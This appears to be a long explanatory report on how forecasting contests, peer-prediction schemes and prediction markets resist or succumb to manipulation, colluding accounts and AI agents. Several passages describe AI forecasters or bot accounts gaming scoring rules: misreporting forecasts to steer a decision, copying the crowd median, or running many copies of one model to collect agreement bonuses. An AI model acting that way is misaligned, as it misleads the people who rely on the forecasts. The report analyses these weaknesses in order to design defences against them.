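A variant called I-ELF holds one such lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty stays optimal as long as forecasters believe the questions are independent.

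The lottery removes the reason to exaggerate, but it is a weak defence against manipulation. In a contest with 100 forecasters, 50 questions and a $10,000 prize, misreporting a probability by fifty percentage points on one question costs an ELF entrant 50 cents in expected winnings. Each of the n entries also starts with a 1/n chance of winning whatever its skill, so someone who fills half the places with mediocre bots will win nearly half the time. A platform that adopted the lottery would have to be stricter about duplicate accounts than one that rewards the top score.

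### Metaculus's contest rules

Metaculus has addressed some of these problems by changing its scoring and others by imposing rules. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* describes a system that divides the prize pool among several forecasters, which weakens the incentive to gamble on first place. The site expected far fewer cases in which one person takes 90% or more of the pool.

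An earlier loophole allowed bots to profit by copying other forecasters. Metaculus calculated that a bot repeating the community median would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won around 15% of the prize pool. Ten such bots would almost certainly have won most of the money. The site now hides the median for a period after a question opens, so bots have to make their own forecasts during that time or score poorly.

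Metaculus' general competition rules allow one entry per person. Entering again through another email address, identity or device voids all of that person's entries. Shared accounts and teams are also barred unless a contest's own rules permit them. Bots usually cannot win prizes, except in the bot tournaments and some other contests, such as the $7,000 Market Pulse tournament. The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which had a $58,000 prize pool, allowed one prize-eligible bot per user, with no human in the loop. Each forecast needed a comment explaining the reasoning, and bot makers had to let staff inspect their code. Under rules from 2024, updating a bot to do well on open questions counted as having a human in the loop.

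These rules work best against people who want the money. To collect a prize, a winner has to sign documents and supply any proof of identity or tax forms Metaculus requests, which makes it hard for one person to collect prizes on ten winning accounts. An operator who only wants to move the forecast never reaches that check and has no reason to fear being disqualified from the prize. A few contests check earlier. For a 2025 student challenge with the research organisation RAND, Metaculus (2025) asked for accounts tied to an institutional email address, which are harder to get in bulk.

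### Forecasters who coordinate

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster acting alone, but forecasters who talk to one another can do better. Suppose three of them put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, they earn a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report 60%, they earn 2.52 or 1.92, a gain of 0.14 either way, which they can share so that each is better off.

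*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that under every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, a group whose members disagree can raise its total payment by coordinating its reports. Under the quadratic score, the gain is the sum of the members' squared distances from the group's average, so tripling those distances multiplies the gain by nine. The result also holds when payments depend on relative scores, for any group that doesn't include every participant. ELF sets each forecaster's chance of winning with the same kind of formula, so a group can raise its joint chance of winning in the same way.

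The forecasters need not know about the scheme. Chun and Shachter point out that a web portal could collect honest forecasts, submit the average under every name and keep the difference in payment. A company running forecasting agents for many clients would be well placed to do this. An operator whose accounts all share one belief gains nothing from the scheme, because there is no disagreement to exploit.

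The harm depends on what the platform does with the reports. In the rain example, the mean is 60% before and after the averaging, but the median rises from 50% to 60%, the disagreement is hidden, and nobody can tell later who forecast better. The platform also can't easily undo the averaging, because any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7% would have earned the group a sure profit.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found payments that rule out such sure profits. An earlier proposal by Freeman and colleagues worked only if nobody could report a probability too close to 0 or 1, and it could require enormous payments. With m experts, Neyman and Roughgarden pay each one

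own quadratic score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average forecast) + α × (probability the others' average gave to what happened),

where α is a constant that must be either negative or very large. The first two terms make a group's total payment depend only on the average of its members' reports. With the last term included, any change in that average lowers the group's total under at least one outcome.

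This settles a theoretical question, but the scheme would be a poor way to pay forecasters on an open platform. With 100 experts, the factor (m − 1)² is 9,801, so nearly all of an expert's pay depends on how badly the others do. If the platform scaled payments so that $100 was at stake, about one cent would depend on the expert's own accuracy. The scheme also allows profits that are likely but not certain. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, every expert believes 50% but reports 100%. Each expects to earn more than if all were honest, because the others' bad forecasts raise its pay. Sybil attacks are a worse problem, because the formula implies that one operator with three or more accounts always maximizes its expected total pay by having them all report 0% or all report 100%.

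### Earning trust and then spending it

Weighting forecasters by track record requires no payments. New accounts start with little influence, which limits what a batch of fresh Sybil accounts can do, and accounts that keep lying lose influence. But an account can still earn trust honestly and then use it to promote one lie. Building such a record used to take a skilled person months, whereas one operator can now have AI agents build many at once. An attacker may also be able to pay trusted users for their influence. Companies once paid users of the news site Digg to rate their articles highly.

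Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, set out a defence with a proven bound, which they call the influence limiter. They designed it for sites that recommend books or films, but it carries over to forecasting if the outcome takes the place of the user's own eventual rating. It works in four steps:

1. The platform records how far each new report moves the current prediction.
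2. When the truth is known, it credits the account if that move reduced the error and debits it if the move increased the error.
3. Before the account's next report takes effect, the platform works out the most harm it could do.
4. If that harm exceeds the account's accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance of c/n, the platform shrinks the move until it fits.

No account can do more than c/n of net damage, so an attacker with n accounts can do at most c in total, however many honest raters there are. Copying earns no credit, because a report that repeats the current prediction doesn't change it. The way to gain the most influence is therefore to report honestly and add something new.

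But the bound covers *net* damage over all questions, and an attacker may care about only one. Suppose the limiter uses squared error and an account wants to push a forecast from 30% to 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.64, so the account needs 0.55 of credit. Moving a forecast from 30% to 20% on an event that doesn't happen earns 0.05, so the account could earn enough credit by making eleven such improvements on uncontested questions. The platform's overall accuracy would be no worse than if the account had never joined, but anyone who relied on the distorted forecast would still have been misled. A platform could cap each account's influence on any single question, but this would mean ignoring some real experts.

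Credit goes to whoever moves the prediction first, so an agent that reads the news around the clock can earn credit for information that others would have added an hour later. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a report. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that it misses attacks that mislead later participants or distort how the system interprets later ratings.

The limiter also loses information from honest newcomers, because it restrains them until they have proved themselves. The total lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), which grows slowly. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of ten makes the bound four times as large. Resnick and Sami also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because a well-informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items. To withstand an unlimited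 number of fake accounts, a system would therefore have to ignore everyone.

Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, studies a different problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. He proves that his protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and that an honest user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users. The protocol protects every honest group at the same time, even groups with incompatible tastes. That flexibility is harder to use when a platform has to publish one forecast for everybody.

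### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast often affects the event it predicts, a possibility this report has so far assumed away. If a newspaper reports a high chance of a bank run, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches the probability that holds once people have seen it. In their bank example 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each brings about the probability it states. The quadratic score averages 0.91 for 10% or 90% but only 0.76 for 60%, since nearly certain events are easier to predict. A forecaster would score the same with 10% as with 90%, so even a tiny bet against the bank could be enough to make them choose 90%.

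Even when only one honest forecast exists, a dishonest one may score better. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening if the platform publishes 30%, and any other forecast pulls the true chance a fifth of the way from 30% towards itself. Under the quadratic score, reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.210. Reporting 23.3% lowers the true chance to 28.7% and the expected penalty to 0.207, because the event becomes slightly more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under this score, the gap between the best-scoring report on a yes-or-no question and the resulting true chance can't exceed the strength of the report's influence (here one fifth) times the report's distance from 50%. The error in this example is 5.3 percentage points, which equals that limit.

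For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes, but the stakes then become extremely uneven. A forecaster might face stakes of millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A large crowd helps more. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a market where each trader has little weight, the forecast is close to honest, because nobody gains much by steering the event. An operator with many accounts doesn't meet this condition, because the accounts have substantial combined weight even if each has little.

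Sometimes no correct forecast exists. A prediction of many Covid-19 cases may lead to restrictions that prevent them, while a prediction of few cases may lead officials to do nothing, and cases then rise. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show that asking for two forecasts, one with restrictions and one without, can make a correct answer possible again. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the decision on restrictions.

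When a decision depends on a forecast, the forecaster can gain by misreporting to change the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which a decision-maker wants a project to succeed. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. A forecaster paid by the logarithmic score expects −0.69 if it reports honestly and the decision-maker picks A. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, and the forecaster expects −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never tested because A is not tried.

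Hudson proposes paying two or more forecasters for their accuracy relative to one another. An easily predicted plan then helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering the decision towards it. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In small experiments, training AI models this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The forecasters must be real competitors, because if one operator runs them all, their payments always add up to zero and the operator loses nothing by having them tell the same lie.

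Boeken and colleagues propose paying forecasters according to an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability it brought about. This gives forecasters no reward for making events predictable. If r is the forecast and officials could observe two independent outcomes under it, x₁ and x₂, the product (r − x₁)(r − x₂) would on average equal the square of the gap. Daily traffic forecasts might come close to meeting this condition, but an election has only one outcome.

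## Rewarding honest answers when no outcome will ever be known

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare answers with. Questions of opinion, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre or whether a comment is offensive, never have one. A forecast for the year 2100 will have one, but far too late to pay anyone for it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) add two less obvious cases in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In the first, only private owners know the facts, such as how often a product breaks down. In the second, the raters decide the outcome themselves, as when an admissions committee member gives an applicant a low rating and then vetoes the application.

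If a platform pays participants for agreeing with one another because there is no outcome to score them against, it penalizes honest people who had an unusual experience. Someone who eats a bad meal at a restaurant with glowing reviews still expects the next customer to like the food, so they earn more by praising it.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' remedy, peer prediction, pays people by how their answers relate to other people's answers, without simply rewarding agreement. It works in four steps:

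1. The platform estimates in advance how one person's experience of a product relates to another's.
2. A rater reports only their own experience.
3. The platform calculates what that report implies about the experience of a second person, the reference rater.
4. It scores this forecast against the reference rater's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad plumbers 15% of the time, and customers think a given plumber has an 80% chance of being good. A review earns money only if it matches another customer's review. A match on "good" pays $1.54, and a match on "bad", the rarer answer, pays $2.62. If the other customer is honest, the expected payments are as follows.

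| What the customer saw | Chance that the other customer reports "good" | Pay for reporting "good" | Pay for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 87% | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | 39% | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty pays $1 more in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove in general that honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, each rater expects to earn most by being honest too. They assume that all raters start with the same beliefs, that the platform knows those beliefs, that raters' experiences are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that raters care only about their expected payment. Their proof does not show that honesty pays best for a rater who expects the others to lie.

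It also offers little protection against an outside stake. In the plumber example, a bribe of more than $1 per review makes lying worthwhile. To withstand a $50 bribe, the platform would have to raise its payments to about $70 for the average honest review.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Platforms rarely know what their participants believed beforehand. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets around this by asking each person two questions: what they think, and what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

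ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 100 people say whether they support a car ban. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. A "yes" scores ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41, while a "no" scores ln(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted.

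This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. A supporter of the ban therefore expects support to be higher than the rest of the crowd will predict. They expect their true answer to be the surprisingly common one, even if they know they are in the minority. Honesty is again guaranteed to be an equilibrium if the crowd is large and its members share the same initial beliefs and update them correctly, but the platform no longer has to know those beliefs.

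Coordinated accounts can exploit the same formula. If one operator adds 20 accounts that all answer "yes" and predict a 20% "yes" share, the actual share rises to 42%. The score for "yes" rises to 0.73 and the score for "no" falls to −0.32. Nobody predicted the false accounts, so the formula rewards their answers as if they were an honest opinion that was more common than expected.

### When everyone gives the same answer

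Peer prediction has a second weakness, which exists even when participants have no outside stake. If all the plumber's customers agree to write "bad" whatever they see, each earns $2.62 per review, against an average of $1.40 for honest reviewing. This is also an equilibrium, since a customer who writes "good" instead matches nobody and earns nothing. Economists call it an uninformative equilibrium because the reports no longer depend on what anyone saw. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that with two possible answers and one reference rater, an equilibrium that pays more than honesty always exists.

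They found a partial remedy that needs at least four raters. The platform pays most when all but one of the other raters agree with a report, and almost nothing when they are unanimous. Real products sometimes fail, so honest customers would tend to produce slightly mixed reviews. This payment rule removes the equilibria in which everyone follows the same simple lying strategy, but a group that can give its members different instructions may still find a profitable way to lie.

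Multi-task mechanisms look at each person's answers to several questions. The original version comes from Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). The platform pays two raters a bonus if they agree about the same item, and charges them a penalty if one rater's answer about one item matches the other's answer about a different item. Raters don't know which items it will use for which purpose. The expected payment is

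chance of agreeing on the same item − chance of agreeing on different items.

Two raters who always say "acceptable" agree every time, whether they are rating the same item or different items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two honest raters who each say "acceptable" 55% of the time, and who agree on 70% of the items they both rate, would agree on different items 50.5% of the time by chance, so they earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195.

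Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended this to questions with more than two answers, where counting exact matches can reward dishonest answers. If people grade essays from 1 to 5, two graders can earn more by reporting every 2 as a 1, because neighbouring grades tend to occur together. In data from 17 online courses, exact matching was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. The paper's correlated agreement mechanism instead counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance.

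They prove that no combination of strategies pays raters more than honesty, and that answering without looking at the item always pays less. This is a much stronger guarantee than showing only that honesty is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the items are interchangeable and that raters have no outside stake, so it doesn't cover, for example, someone rating a friend's restaurant.

### Copies of one model

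The penalty makes it unprofitable to give the same answer every time, but accounts can still profit when their answers match for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose two accounts use the same language model, agree on 95% of items and say "acceptable" 55% of the time. They earn 0.95 − 0.505 = 0.445, more than twice what the honest pair earns, however poor the model's judgement is. They need not be colluding or even know of each other. Accounts that share an operator can also coordinate deliberately by basing every answer on an irrelevant feature of the item, such as its length. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that participants who coordinate on such a signal may earn more than honest ones.

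In a mixed crowd, the profit from using the model depends on the share of copies. If a copy and a human agree only ten percentage points more often than chance, using the model pays more than honest work once copies make up about 22% of the other participants. The true threshold is probably lower, because copying a model's answer also takes less effort.

Some researchers now apply peer prediction to language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model earns a reward according to how much its answer helps a judge model predict another model's answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has a similar aim, but its guarantee assumes that the agents choose their strategies independently. That assumption may be reasonable in a laboratory, but it fails on an open platform where one operator runs several agents. *It Takes Two* (2024),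 a peer-prediction design for people who check blockchain computations, considers collusion, but only by groups that can't create fake identities. Jurca and Faltings point out that no payment scheme can work if one operator controls every account and pools the earnings, because the operator will choose whatever pays most regardless of the truth.

### Discounting what a language model would have said

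Language-model answers are already common in paid online work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 44% had noticed such answers in their own data. The researchers mostly spotted them from the style of the text or from suspiciously fast answers. Ratings and votes have no writing style to check. Even for text, detectors are unreliable at the false-alarm rates organisers can accept, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which also cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences show signs of a language model.

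Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore adapted correlated agreement in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The platform first has a language model answer the questions, then compares workers only within groups of items that received the same answer from the model. If the model calls a group of comments offensive, a worker who copies it will say "offensive" for nearly all of them. That worker will match other workers about as often on different comments as on the same one, so the bonus and penalty roughly cancel. Honest people still disagree with the model about some of these comments, and they tend to disagree about the same ones.

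The researchers tested this on 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. They replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4. They also added some who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how well two methods separated the original workers from the cheaters, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A tenth of trials scored below the figure in brackets.

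| Task | Correlated agreement | Zhang and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The average improvement is small on the three comment-rating tasks and large on the preference task, where the older method sometimes ranked cheaters above honest workers. The newer method usually beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the platform's model answered only half the questions. If the platform doesn't know which model the cheaters use, it can calculate a score for each likely model and use the lowest one.

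There are reasons to expect worse results now. All five models in the tests were old or small, and the method relies on people agreeing with one another in ways that no model reproduces. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a model's labels can blend into a group of human annotators. Agreement patterns will be of little use for detecting a model on tasks where it passes such a test. Zhang and colleagues also found that two answers from the same model stayed correlated even after controlling for a third. Their strong guarantee, which covers every kind of cheating, assumes that this correlation is close to zero. Their weaker guarantee covers only workers who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly, so someone who does the work and then blends their judgement with the model's could still profit.

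The method also targets people who want to save effort, but a strategic participant may be willing to do the work. An account that answers 199 items carefully and lies about one will barely change its average score. The method could work well for limiting the influence of honest AI participants on a platform that admits them. Fifty accounts that repeat the output of the platform's own model would add almost no information and earn almost nothing.

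### Markets that settle themselves

Forecasting platforms could pay for very long-range forecasts in a similar way. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A participant who moved the forecast from p to q earns

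r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

Someone who raised the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and someone who lowered it from 70% to 50% loses the same amount. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead.

The flat fee is there because participants can influence those who come soon after them. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' examples, a participant believes the probability is 49% but could plausibly have seen evidence for 99%. If they claim 99% and are scored against a poorly informed successor who believes them, their score rises from −0.69 to about −0.06. Scoring them against someone much later solves this if enough people with new evidence come in between to correct the lie.

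Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. They assume that participants are rational, start with the same beliefs and each take part once. They also assume that each participant has some evidence, and that this evidence is independent of the others' evidence given the true answer. AI agents that share a model and read the same news are likely to violate this independence assumption.

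Uninformative equilibria exist here too, but they are unattractive because only the first participant earns anything if everyone repeats the same number. That may still be enough for a single operator with several accounts. The first account moves the forecast from 50% to 95%, the others repeat 95% until the market closes, and the first account earns 0.49.

The operator's best chance is to flood the market near the end. A market designed for an average of 60 forecasts closes with probability 1/60 after each one, so an operator that submits 60 in a row has a 64% chance of supplying the final forecast, which sets both the published figure and everyone's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts, but that wouldn't help much against 60 accounts in a row. They also suggest ending the market with a group of trusted participants. This would work much better, but the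 result would depend heavily on a small panel's judgement.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, which evidence from ordinary markets can't replace. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which were later found to be correct for 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their pay, so their accuracy doesn't show how people would trade if they knew the final price would settle their bets.

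## Moving the price in a prediction market

An ordinary prediction market eventually settles every bet according to the outcome, so a trader who pushes the price away from the truth should expect to lose money. But the loss may be small, and a trader with a stake outside the market may be willing to accept it. The danger depends on how much it costs to move the price and how soon other traders move it back.

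### Order books

Polymarket and Kalshi match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to trade. Suppose the highest offer to buy a contract is 50 cents, and sellers are asking 52 cents for 200 contracts, 53 cents for another 300 and 55 cents for the rest. Someone who buys the first 500 spends $263, and the cheapest contract left then costs 55 cents. If each contract was worth 51 cents, the buyer has overpaid by just $8. The higher price lasts until somebody offers to sell for less, which could take a second in a busy market or days in a neglected one.

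A market's liquidity is the amount of money it takes to move the price by a given amount. Much of it comes from market makers, people or programs that always quote a price so that others can trade at any time. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 Polymarket markets early in the year. The typical market had the equivalent of 32 equally active wallets posting offers, but one to three wallets dominated some niche markets. For contracts priced around 50 cents, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was usually about 2 cents, so a trader who spotted an error of less than a cent could not profit by correcting it.

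*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) compiles every trade on the exchange's first version, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. Across the whole site, the top 1% of wallets that posted offers accounted for 84% of the volume on that side of the trades. If a few of these market makers withdrew, many prices would become much easier to move.

### A market maker that follows a formula

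Many questions attract too few traders to fill an order book. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a program should act as the market maker. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes programs that work as an ordinary market when many people trade and as a plain scoring rule when only one person does. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) analysed further in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A trader who moves the price from p to q ends up with a profit or loss of

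b × ln(q ÷ p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't.

This is the logarithmic score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, multiplied by a constant b that the market's sponsor chooses. To raise the price from p to q, a trader must pay the most they could lose, which is

b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

With b = $1,000, raising the price from 50% to 70% costs $511. The trader receives 847 contracts and either makes $336 or loses $511. If 50% was the right probability, the trader loses $87 on average.

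| Price pushed from 50% to | Money needed | Average loss if 50% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $105 | $5 |
| 70% | $511 | $87 |
| 90% | $1,609 | $511 |
| 99% | $3,912 | $1,614 |

Moving the price slightly costs little, just as small lies lose little under the quadratic score, because the average loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion. Moving the price 20 points costs about 17 times as much, on average, as moving it 5 points. But spreading the trades over many accounts saves no money here, because the total cost depends only on where the price starts and ends.

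Whoever moves the price back to 50% gains, on average, the $87 that the manipulator loses. To keep the price at 70%, the manipulator would have to spend another $511, and lose another $87 on average, every time someone corrected it. A sponsor can double the cost of an attack by doubling b, but the sponsor's maximum loss, b × ln 2 ($693 in this example), would also double. Honest traders would then need twice as much money to correct a price that was wrong to begin with.

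### The argument that manipulators help

Manipulation might improve a market, because the manipulator's losses go to better-informed traders. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue this in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, using a model based on the work of the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders profit from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the facts. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price close to some target. The other traders know about the manipulator but not the exact target.

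If traders know that a candidate's supporters usually push the price up by five points, they can subtract five points, so the average push has no effect. They can't predict how far a particular push will differ from the average, so that difference acts as random noise. In Kyle's basic model, when the noise doubles, an informed trader trades twice as much and expects twice the profit, but the price is exactly as accurate as before. Accuracy improves only if traders do more research because of the higher profit. Hanson and Oprea show that this can happen, and that a more unpredictable manipulator can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

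Hanson concluded in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a real-money market should become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate it.

The argument holds only if traders have enough money, can get better information and are paying attention. Hanson and Oprea's 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. Real traders have limited money and dislike betting it all on one question. They may also not know that a manipulator is present, and so could mistake the price change for a response to news.

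Manipulation is also less likely to be corrected in thin markets, because traders earn little by correcting it. In the example above, undoing a five-point push earns $5 on average, and few people would research a congressional primary for that. AI agents could make smaller corrections worthwhile. At $8 per researched forecast, the price Astral Codex Ten paid, an agent could profitably correct the 20-point error but not the five-point one.

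### Random bets on 817 markets

The best field evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Earlier studies had mostly examined suspected attempts at manipulation, which made it hard to know what the price would have been without them. Rasooly and Rozzi instead ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024, randomly assigning each market to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price had risen by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it had fallen by five, and in the third they did nothing.

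Manifold users traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. No bet cost more than 200 units, or about $2. Each market had at least ten traders, and the average was 27. Rasooly and Rozzi recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

Immediately after the bets, prices were ten points higher in the "yes" group than in the "no" group, after adjusting for small differences beforehand. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had undone only about 44% of the effect in two months, much of it in the first week. In markets that were still open after 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points.

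Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared within a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

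All five differences point in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts, but only the one for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. Recent activity seems to matter more than a large total built up over months, presumably because it shows that people are still watching the market. The Metaculus result is also useful because a forecast on another site gives traders a reason to doubt a sudden price change. That protection would weaken if the other site's forecasters were copying the market.

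Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations for why the effects lasted. Traders who dislike risk will bet only part of their money against a price they think is wrong. In a simulated market, 11 such traders undid only about 40% of a five-point push, even when they had plenty of time and ignored the price in forming their own opinions. Traders may also treat a higher price as evidence that someone knows something they don't. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own estimate, they didn't correct the push at all.

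A follow-up suggests that the use of play money does not explain the results. In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a currency that users could redeem for roughly a dollar per unit. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 of them, at an average cost of $15.72 and a maximum of $175. The initial eight-point gap between the two groups narrowed considerably, but prices in the "yes" group were still higher on each of the six days with full data. Manifold closed these markets on the day the data collection was due to end, so there is no evidence on longer-term effects. Prices seemed to correct faster than in the main experiment, probably because the markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, other traders undid 43% of the effect in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones.

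These results count against the common assumption that other traders will quickly undo any manipulation. They don't refute Hanson and Oprea, whose traders know that a manipulator may be present, because nobody on Manifold had been told to expect random bets. Rasooly and Rozzi think a real manipulator could do better than they did by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts. But a much larger price change might look suspicious and disappear sooner.

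### Large traders and deep markets

An attempt to move the price in a famous market may fail within hours. One morning in October 2012, a large order on the site InTrade raised Mitt Romney's price in the US presidential race from just under 41 cents to nearly 49. According to Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, the price quickly fell back and the media barely noticed.

Kalshi gives a more recent example from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, a trader put more than $1 million into contracts on Spencer Pratt, a former reality-television star, and Kalshi says this moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi measured this on its own market and has a commercial interest in the result. It also chose the example, which came from a race that had drawn a lot of attention. The claim is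 plausible for a market with many well-funded traders, but it is weak evidence about a contract that almost nobody follows.

A quick recovery also doesn't mean the price was right. DeFi Rate's *Pratt Falls to Third in LA Mayor Race* says Pratt dropped to third place as the count went on, and cites Kalshi's report that his odds of advancing to the runoff fell from 82% to 23%. The traders who absorbed the $1 million had defended a price that turned out to be a poor guide.

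In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much money a manipulator needs. Their market had 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than anyone else, who always valued the contract ten points too high. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

That figure sounds reassuring, but their mathematical analysis shows that it isn't a safe threshold. In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order grows with their budget and with the gap between their valuation and the price. Purchases and sales balance when

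price = (1 − ρ) × informed traders' estimate + ρ × whale's valuation,

where ρ is the whale's share of the money. The price is therefore a mean weighted by money. A whale with 40% of the money and a ten-point error moves it by four points. If the informed traders' estimate is 50% and the whale trades as though the event were certain, the formula gives a five-point shift with only 10% of the money. Manipulators have no reason to limit themselves to a ten-point error, and in a thin market 10% of the money may be a trivial sum.

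Smart and colleagues also varied how much the other traders relied on the market price when making their own estimates. A little reliance did not greatly change how quickly the price recovered from a whale's push. When traders relied on the price completely, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. AI agents that rely on market prices would bring a real market closer to that extreme.

Well-informed traders in the simulation profited from the whale's mistakes, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the model held the number of traders and the quality of their information fixed, so it can't show whether those profits would lead to more research and better prices.

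A large bet isn't necessarily manipulation. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, but observers couldn't tell from the bet alone whether the trader expected him to win or only wanted to make him appear stronger.

Traders may move the price in one market to win a bet in another on the same platform. In September 2024, Polymarket had a side market that depended on the price in its main presidential market. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports that traders accused wealthy participants of distorting the main price to win a $4 million pot. If the allegation is true, their losses in the main market were a cost of winning the side bet.

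US regulators can punish this conduct. Mike Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said in 2026 that the agency would consider a manipulation case against anyone who artificially drove up a price, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*. Such a case requires evidence of intent, which is hard to obtain when the trader can claim to have believed in the bet.

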